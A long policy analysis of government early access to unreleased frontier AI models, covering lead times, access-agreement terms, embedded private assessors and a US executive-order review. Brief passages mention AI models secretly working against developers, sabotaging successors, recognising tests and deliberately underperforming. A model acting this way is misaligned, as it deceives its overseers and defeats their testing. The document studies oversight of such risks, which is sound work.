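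If a developer never releases its best model, officials promised access a set number of days before release will never see it. They would need a right to access that begins when the developer starts using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. A model used only inside a company also has no customers to complain when something goes wrong.

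California's quarterly summaries help with models that stay internal for a long time but are less reliable for short periods. If Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use had started on a random date, there would have been a slightly better than even chance that no quarterly summary was due before the announcement.

### How much progress fits into the warning

The same lead time now covers more AI progress than it used to. METR measures this progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks.

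If the time horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. Thirty days is a little over a quarter of a 3.6-month doubling time, so the time horizon grows by about 21% in 30 days.

| Period | Growth with 3.6-month doubling | Growth with 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| 30 days | 21% | 10% |
| 42 days, as for Mythos Preview | 30% | 15% |
| 90 days | 77% | 34% |
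| 7 months, as for GPT-4 | 285% | 100% |

At the faster rate, models progress as much in 30 days as they previously did in 58. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and another month on the trend would take them to about 33 hours.

The growth rate matters more for test preparation and competition than for the danger of the tested model, which does not become more capable during a month's delay. A 21% increase in task length also does not mean a 21% increase in danger. Testers who hear about a run when pretraining begins, four months before release, have to prepare for a frontier where task length will have slightly more than doubled by the time they finish. Tests that are hard today may then be too easy to be informative. A developer that waits 30 days also loses more of its lead over competitors than it would have two years ago, so it will probably resist long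 delays more strongly.

The trend itself is uncertain. METR said in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its estimates depended somewhat on which tasks it chose. It had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Public models may also make progress look slower than it is, so a government that extrapolates from them could expect a capability to arrive months after a company already has it. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He argues that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. METR's *Independent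 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of this, but the redactions make a fair case for confidential reports.

### The extra time before open-weight models catch up

Defenders still have some time after a closed model's public release, until a similar open-weight model is available to download. UK AISI treats this lag as preparation time for defenders. In July 2026, it estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

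The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each needed a particular hacking skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. UK AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. UK AISI also put little effort into getting the open-weight models to perform their best, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

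CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that a newer model from GLM-5.2's developer lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The average lag across all kinds of task since January had been four months, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

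It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that each generation of open models takes half as long as the last to match the first closed model of its era. But Edwards and Emberson found a gap slightly larger than the three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. These studies use different tests and compare different models, so they could all be right. UK AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps it saw in April 2026. Officials should therefore plan on no more than four months.

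Even four months adds a lot to a 30-day warning. A government that had Mythos Preview from the first day of internal use would have had 42 days before the announcement and, at the usual lag, another four to seven months before anyone could download a similar model. In Qualys' data, organisations had fixed about 65% of known-exploited cases after 30 days and about 87% after six months. The extra time does not help against attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights.

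When open-weight models catch up, they can also be far cheaper to use. One long attempt on a simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. Attackers who could previously afford a handful of attempts might then be able to afford dozens.

### When there is no clear starting date

All these calculations need a date to count from, and frequent updates make that date harder to find. Anthony Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts major releases from seven developers, which came an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 days apart in 2024 and 14 days apart in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 23 releases, or about one every eight days. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, nearly matching the 2023 pace of all seven developers combined. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5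 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, describes models as increasingly changing through continuous, incremental updates. akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* reports weekly improvement cycles for xAI's Grok 4.2.

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it every month with another 5 × 10^24. After four updates, the total reaches 10^26. The company never started a run of that size, and the fourth update may have changed the model no more than the third did. Depending on how a rule defines a run, the company might have had to give notice before pretraining, at the fourth update or never.

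If a developer updates a model every week, officials who begin a 30-day test will be four versions behind when they finish. They would never finish if they started again with each version, but if they ignored the updates, they could miss an important change.

Developers could deal with the first problem by reporting the cumulative compute behind a model, including any earlier model it was built from, and saying when they expect the total to cross a threshold. For testing, officials could run the full set of tests on one fixed snapshot and a short set on each later version. A marked improvement on the short tests would restart the testing period. Officials would have to decide in advance how large an improvement counts, because a developer about to release a model will tend to think the latest change is small.

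## Agreeing the terms of early access

Officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers grant access under voluntary agreements, and the terms largely determine how much officials can do with the lead time. A month of testing is much less useful if officials have only the customer version, which refuses the requests they most need to try.

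### From a promise to signed agreements

Rishi Sunak announced the first promise of this kind at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the United Kingdom "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Because of the word "or", a company could arguably keep the promise by putting officials ahead of other customers on launch day, without ever letting them test the model before release. Sunak did not mention a number of days, and UK AISI did not yet exist.

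UK AISI now reports that it gets leading models before their release, but it has not published the terms. The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both are short, non-binding statements about cooperation across many areas of government, and neither sets a testing period.

Seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 to help ensure that their products were safe before release, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The commitments gave no government agency a right to test a model. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed the first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute announced that it would receive major new models before and after their release, work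 with the companies on how to test the models, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with three more developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and says CAISI can test models before and after release, use classified environments and bring in evaluators from other parts of government. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, and some were on models that were still unreleased. The count seems to include tests after release, so we can't use it to work out how often officials had access before release.

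NIST has announced all of these agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot tell which clauses CAISI renegotiated. The emphasis has moved, though, from safety research to national security and "the state of international AI competition". Similarly, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

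It makes sense to keep some terms secret, since a description of how testers connect to an unreleased model would help a thief. Disclosing the number of days of access or the rules on publication doesn't carry that risk. When these terms are secret too, a company cannot check whether a rival got easier ones, and legislators cannot judge whether the voluntary system is good enough. Governments could publish a standard agreement and keep only the security arrangements in a confidential annex.

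### The pressure on Meta

By June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. The Trump administration had been pressing the company by email to submit its most capable models for review, according to a New York Times report cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc calls the reviews voluntary, "at least in name".

*US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), published the same day, covered the White House's request, and the quotation in its title suggests that a deal was close. Public statements do not make clear whether Meta has signed since.

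Earlier that year, Meta had joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Meta was therefore not opposed to all outside assessment, and its argument with the government was probably over particular terms. An agreement with Meta would have been unusually valuable if the company released more open-weight models, as it often had before, because nobody can recall such models after release.

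### What an agreement has to settle

The table lists the main points on which a developer and a government are likely to disagree. The last column covers the American agreements. More is public about them than about the British ones.

| Term | What the developer tends to want | What the government tends to want | What is public about the US agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | To share only models it plans to release, in nearly final form | Internal models and earlier versions as well | CAISI tests models before release and has tested some that remained unreleased |
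| Days before release | A short period that it can adjust | Enough time for a full set of tests | No number of days |
| Type of access | The interface its customers use | Reduced safeguards, visible reasoning and sometimes the weights | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards |
| Computers | Its own | Its own, at least for secret tests | No information on who owns the machines |
| Classified work | Results that its engineers can act on | Secrecy for the test questions | Classified testing is possible |
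| Staff | A say in who the testers are | Its own choice of testers | Evaluators can come from across government; no terms on clearances |
| Ownership of results | Control over a confidential record | Freedom to keep, compare and share the results | No terms on ownership |
| Publication | An advance copy and the right to remove secrets | Freedom to warn people | No terms on publication |
| Unfinished tests | To release on schedule | More time | Testing can continue after release; no known duty to wait |

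### Which version, and how early

The 2024 announcement covered "major new models", which leaves open who decides what is major. A company could call a big improvement an update and argue that the agreement doesn't cover it. A list of model names has the same weakness. It would be safer to cover any version that scores much better on an agreed set of short tests, whatever the company calls it.

Officials also have to decide whether they want earlier versions or only the one released to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is not enough. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring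 and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. As evidence, Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which it says arose much too early in development for final testing to catch.

Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its first two reasons are strong. They matter less if the government mainly wants to know what criminals could do with a released product. In that case, the final version matters most, and earlier versions are useful chiefly because officials can start sooner.

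Starting access earlier can also settle much of the disagreement over how many days testers get. Suppose a full set of tests takes four people 20 working days. If the developer hands over the finished model two weeks before launch, the government needs eight testers to finish in ten working days, and the tests must be able to run in parallel. The developer also doesn't want a finished product to sit unused. If access instead begins when employees start using the model widely, the government can test it while the company prepares the launch. For Claude Mythos Preview, this would have given officials 42 days before partners received the model, without delaying anyone.

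### Levels of access

An account on the ordinary customer interface is the easiest form of access for a developer to provide. It is the right tool for testing safeguards, but testers who rely on it can badly underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. Testers would see it complete about six. If somebody later found a way around the refusals, the model could complete about 54 more tasks than the testers had seen.

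Testers therefore also want a version with weaker safeguards or none. This version is more dangerous than anything the developer sells, so the developer will probably want to limit the number of accounts and log how testers use them. NIST says developers "frequently" hand over such versions, so this may be a common practice and not a duty under every agreement. Ideally officials would get both versions, because a model with alarming abilities may still have good safeguards, and they need to know whether the problem lies in the abilities or the safeguards.

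Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. The full text gives testers another kind of evidence, because they can check it for signs that a model has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly. They still have to be careful, since the reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

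The deepest access is to the model's weights. Testers who have them can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity as it runs. Developers have good reason to resist, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. A company could instead keep the weights and fine-tune the model on the testers' instructions. If the company is about to publish the weights anyway, the objection about theft mostly disappears, and officials have a particularly good case for getting them early.

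### Computers, classified work and staff

If the tests run on the developer's computers, the developer can usually see the questions, which is a problem when they are secret. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may reveal which step government chemists consider the hardest. If the tests run on the government's computers, the questions stay private, but the weights have to leave the company, so the government's security must be at least as good as the developer's. As a compromise, the developer could install a sealed machine in a government building, set up so that neither side can copy the other's secrets.

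The two sides also have to agree on who pays for the computing. A government might accept free use of a model, but if the company limits that use, it also limits how thoroughly the government can test the model. Before testing starts, the agreement should guarantee a minimum amount of computing, including enough for long attempts at difficult tasks.

When testing involves classified work, both the testers and at least a few of the developer's employees need clearances, so that officials can discuss the results with the developer. Otherwise officials may be able to tell the company that its model failed a test but not what to fix. Background checks take months, so the developer should choose these employees well before it has a model to test.

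A developer may also ask to approve the testers. The agreement can reasonably let it object to someone who owns shares in a competitor, for example, but a general veto would let it keep out the tester most likely to find a problem.

### Results, publication and unfinished tests

The terms on ownership need to cover both the tests and the results. Governments will want to keep their test questions private, because a developer could train its next model on the answers and make the test useless. They also need to keep the results so they can compare a company's models over time. The developer mainly needs enough detail to fix its model and some assurance that its results will not reach competitors. The agreement can give the developer the results and a few examples of failures without giving it the full test.

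In the United States, freedom of information law exempts confidential business information, but a developer may still want the agreement to specify which material counts. The developer will also want to know which agencies can see the results. NIST says evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, so developers should assume that people outside CAISI will see the results. Sharing the results helps officials who have to act on a warning, but it may make a company more cautious about what it hands over.

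It is harder to agree on what happens when tests are unfinished at release. The American agreements allow testing to continue afterward, which is reasonable for a closed model but inadequate for an open-weight model. Even without a right to delay release, an agreement could require testers to run the most important tests first and give the developer interim results a week before launch. It could also let officials state publicly which tests they did not finish, which would make it harder for the developer to advertise a partial test as government approval.

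### Why companies sign without being forced

Government testers can offer help that companies cannot easily buy. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The government's advantage is greater in nuclear security. A developer cannot check by itself whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because the people who know those secrets are not allowed to share them.

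Some companies also want to sell to the government, which gives officials leverage separate from the testing agreement. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". The motive is weaker for a start-up with no government customers. Such sales also carry a risk, because an agency that depends on a company's products may be slow to publish bad news about them.

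Companies also care about their reputations, especially once their competitors have joined. Staying out was not unusual when the first two developers signed in 2024, but by June 2026 Meta's absence was a news story. Something similar happened with private assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access after Anthropic had made the same promise.

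Finally, companies may hope that cooperation will spare them stricter laws. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But cooperation gives a company only limited protection. President Biden signed an order with compulsory reporting just over three months after the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

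Together, these motives explain fairly well why large American developers sign early access agreements. They are much weaker for foreign companies and small developers, and they can be too weak even for a large company when testing matters most. A developer has the most to gain from skipping the tests when it is racing a competitor to launch and expects its model to do badly in them.

### What private assessors have obtained

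Developers have disclosed far more about their terms with private assessors than about their terms with governments, so officials can use the private terms as a starting point in negotiations. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR "employee-like access". The company explained that it cannot publish some safety-relevant information, such as details of its computing power and training, but outside evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

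Six METR evaluators have moved into Anthropic, which has no veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

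A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest. The details of Apollo's pilot come from Mowshowitz and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

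| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring records | A handful of models with full reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | Editorial control, but no published results on internal-only models |
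| Removal of secrets | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it |
| What assessors can say about the limits | Whether removals significantly affected their findings | How removals affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this mattered |

The other two OpenAI pilots have narrower purposes. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He thinks OpenAI deserves credit for starting the programme voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

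A developer with the right to remove secrets from a study can remove a great deal. In METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it used this right heavily, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

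METR also used that freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the public version of Anthropic's report would have had much less basis for that judgment. This is one case at one company, but it suggests that deep access can produce a useful second opinion even when the public cannot see most of the evidence.

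### What governments might copy

Governments could adopt several of these terms with little change. The most useful is probably Transluce's right to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If a government tester asked for a version without safeguards and did not get it, readers of the test results would need to know. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government's testing agreement could name a senior person at the company who must respond to disputes within a day or two, since a three-week dispute could use up most of the testing period.

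Apollo's rule on conversations with employees is worth adapting too. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Government testers could ask for important answers in writing from someone authorised to speak for the company. These answers would be more reliable than those given to a private assessor, because knowingly making a false statement to federal officials can be a crime in the United States.

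The terms on who can see the results would also need to change. A government might accept a ban on publishing results about internal-only models if it could still warn its own agencies, but a ban on sharing those results within government would defeat the purpose of early access. The agreement should treat the two separately. Transluce's full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but a government would want its own unredacted copy.

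Governments would find it harder to get employee-like access. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners are public officials working under banking law. Without similar rules, a developer may fear that anything officials see will reach the police, a regulator or an intelligence agency. Employees may also talk less openly, and foreign customers may be uneasy about American officials inside the company.

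Placing officials at companies would also take a lot of people. Six at each of the five companies that have announced agreements with CAISI would mean 30 specialists, more than a quarter of UK AISI's technical staff if it has about 100. For companies that already host private assessors, governments could start with fewer people by asking for the assessors' unredacted reports, and then send their own testers to examine the findings that most need classified knowledge.

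## The thirty-day review in the United States

CAISI's agreements are separate deals with individual companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design one procedure that any leading American developer could choose to use. This procedure is the fullest trial of voluntary early access so far. The order is public, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out is not, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

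### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump gave the work to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps defend military networks. Section 3(a) of the White House order required them to build a classified set of tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and choose a threshold. A model that crosses that threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

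Whether a model qualifies depends only on its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, however much compute it took to train.

Section 3(b) describes voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive the model before its general release.

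A company that asks about an unfinished model in effect gives officials advance notice. But companies don't have to ask at any particular stage, or at all, and the order doesn't require them to report training runs. Officials who rely on the order will know about a coming model only when its developer decides to tell them.

The bar on mandatory licensing in section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models in the same month.

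The designation is also less voluntary than the access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a policy group, said: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's text, but the NSA needs the company's cooperation to label a closed model before release, because it can't test a model it doesn't have. After release, it can test the model like any other customer, but by then the 30 days are irrelevant. The order attaches no duties to the label, though a company might still worry about what other agencies would do with it.

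### Thirty days before what

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports incorrectly count back from the public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes access "for 30 days prior to publication". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* make the same mistake. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) correctly counts back from the planned release to trusted partners.

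Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, officials could have it from 1 September, 91 days before the public. On the mistaken reading, they would get it on 1 November, a month after the partners. If testers found specific flaws on their first day with the model, and organisations patched them at the rate Qualys measured for known-exploited flaws, they would have fixed about 79% of cases by the public release under the order, compared with about 65% on the mistaken reading.

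The partner stage can also be very short. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On a schedule like that, the two readings give almost the same date.

Thirty days is also a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model the day before its partners received it would still be within "up to 30 days". The order doesn't specify which date to count from if a company skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public, though officials would presumably count back from the public release.

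### From ninety days to thirty

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry reportedly wanted 14. In May, Trump called off a signing ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense reported.

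Whether Sacks is right depends on when the developer hands over the model. Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners received it. A 30-day review would have fitted into that period, but a 90-day review would have delayed partners' access by about seven weeks. GPT-5.5 reportedly went from base model to release in a month, so to avoid a delay, even a 30-day review would have had to start before most of the later training.

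Organisations would also fix fewer ordinary flaws in the shorter period, about 12% in 30 days compared with 32% in 90. Thirty days is still a defensible compromise for cyber defence, as long as developers use most of that time and testers find specific flaws early.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed it to companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported.

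The table compares the order with what people briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| At what stage? | Developers can ask about models under development | As close to public release as possible |
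| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| What protects the model? | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | Secure storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and government choose them together | Not known |

The reported definition is broader than the order's in one way, since a national security risk need not involve hacking. It is also much vaguer, because neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. One source told Axios that the government was basically telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI, which can be fairly sure that its best model counts, but a company slightly behind the leaders can be much less sure about its own.

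The preference for nearly finished models is in tension with the part of the order about models under development. Testing a late version gives more relevant results, but if the model is almost ready when the 30 days begin, the company has to either delay the release or cut the review short. Sacks said the shorter period would avoid such a delay.

It is also unclear from the reports whose employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limits to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, joining the review could stop a company from using its best model for a month, which would be a serious setback for a developer that relies on AI to write its code. The limits would also be among the few restrictions anywhere on internal use. They may instead apply to government employees, which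 would fit the order's requirement to guard against insider risk.

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The exclusion of open-weight models is probably the framework's biggest gap, since nobody can withdraw them after release. The administration also wants American open models to be the world's first choice. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued for this at a security conference on the day the White House told companies about the exclusion, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

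Including open-weight models in the review would not have brought in the Chinese ones that worry Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that". But that doesn't justify leaving out American open-weight models, whose developers might well have agreed to a review.

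Smaller developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps or harms them. Avoiding a review may help them catch up, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They also fear that the federal government is settling the rules with a few dominant firms.

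Keeping the document private makes this worse. Semafor reported that companies that missed the briefing may opt out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. A few smaller companies did attend, according to Forlini, so size alone did not determine who heard the rules. The White House could address most of the complaint by publishing a short guide to whom to contact, which models to ask about and how officials will protect them.

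### Which models the government has reviewed

The government was reviewing new models before it had a framework. The table lists the clearest cases from the summer of 2026.

| Model | What happened | Under the August framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce restricted foreign access in June; Anthropic took the models offline, then restored them after security work with the government | No |
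| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited release from 26 June to partners approved by the administration; general release on 9 July after tests by CAISI | No |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google announced on 21 July that the government had received it before release | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary government review before its release in September | Probably |

Commerce imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of the two models, so this was not a case of voluntary access. Anthropic disputed the order but pulled the models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute because of the government's own restriction.

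OpenAI was in a weaker position to refuse when the administration then asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It had been working with the government on the release since before the Anthropic dispute, and officials had already seen a preview of the model's abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but publicly objected to making this kind of access process the "long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

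The limited release lasted 13 days. CAISI did additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Sending experts is a sensible way to save time, since testers may otherwise wait days to learn whether a strange result comes from the model or from their own setup. But partners already had the model during some of the tests, whereas the order would have officials do their testing before partners get access.

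OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a company has used the framework. It was the first model to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's own classification of cyber risk. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the voluntary review a "productive process". The commerce secretary was interviewing him at an event, so he had little incentive to criticize it. OpenAI and the government have not disclosed how many days officials had, whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model or whether the review changed anything.

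Six days before Altman's remark, the NSA's deputy director declined to name any developer that had given his agency an unreleased system. So the framework was either very new when OpenAI used it or already operating in secret. Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so it is hard to tell where the older arrangements ended and the new one began.

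### A voluntary review with pressure behind it

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or say which legal power officials had used. If some were Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the claim adds little to what was already known, but if they were others, the government has gone well beyond what the order describes.

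Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how voluntary the system is. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" for a president acting without Congress, because existing security laws give no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model. Jessica Ji, a CSET analyst interviewed for the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), described a system of "soft compliance" in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

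Both can be right, because the government may be unable to demand a copy of a model and still be able to make it very hard to sell. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 a few weeks after Commerce had restricted the company's main competitor, and OpenAI's executives probably took that example into account.

This informal power can protect people when there is no time to pass a law, but it also makes the rules unpredictable. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask which criteria officials were using and why they had restricted Anthropic, neither of which a company could have learned from the text of the order.

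### What the NSA wants from access

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a released model through the company's service, install one on a government network or test one before release. Only the last is early access as the order defines it. A separate directive from June also requires intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, so Kosiba may have been talking about buying AI as much as checking it.

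The two purposes can conflict. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA uses Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can help the manufacturer fix it or keep it secret for use in spying. The NSA also decides which models the framework covers. There is no public evidence that its interest in using a model has affected those decisions, but that interest is a good reason to have somebody else check them.

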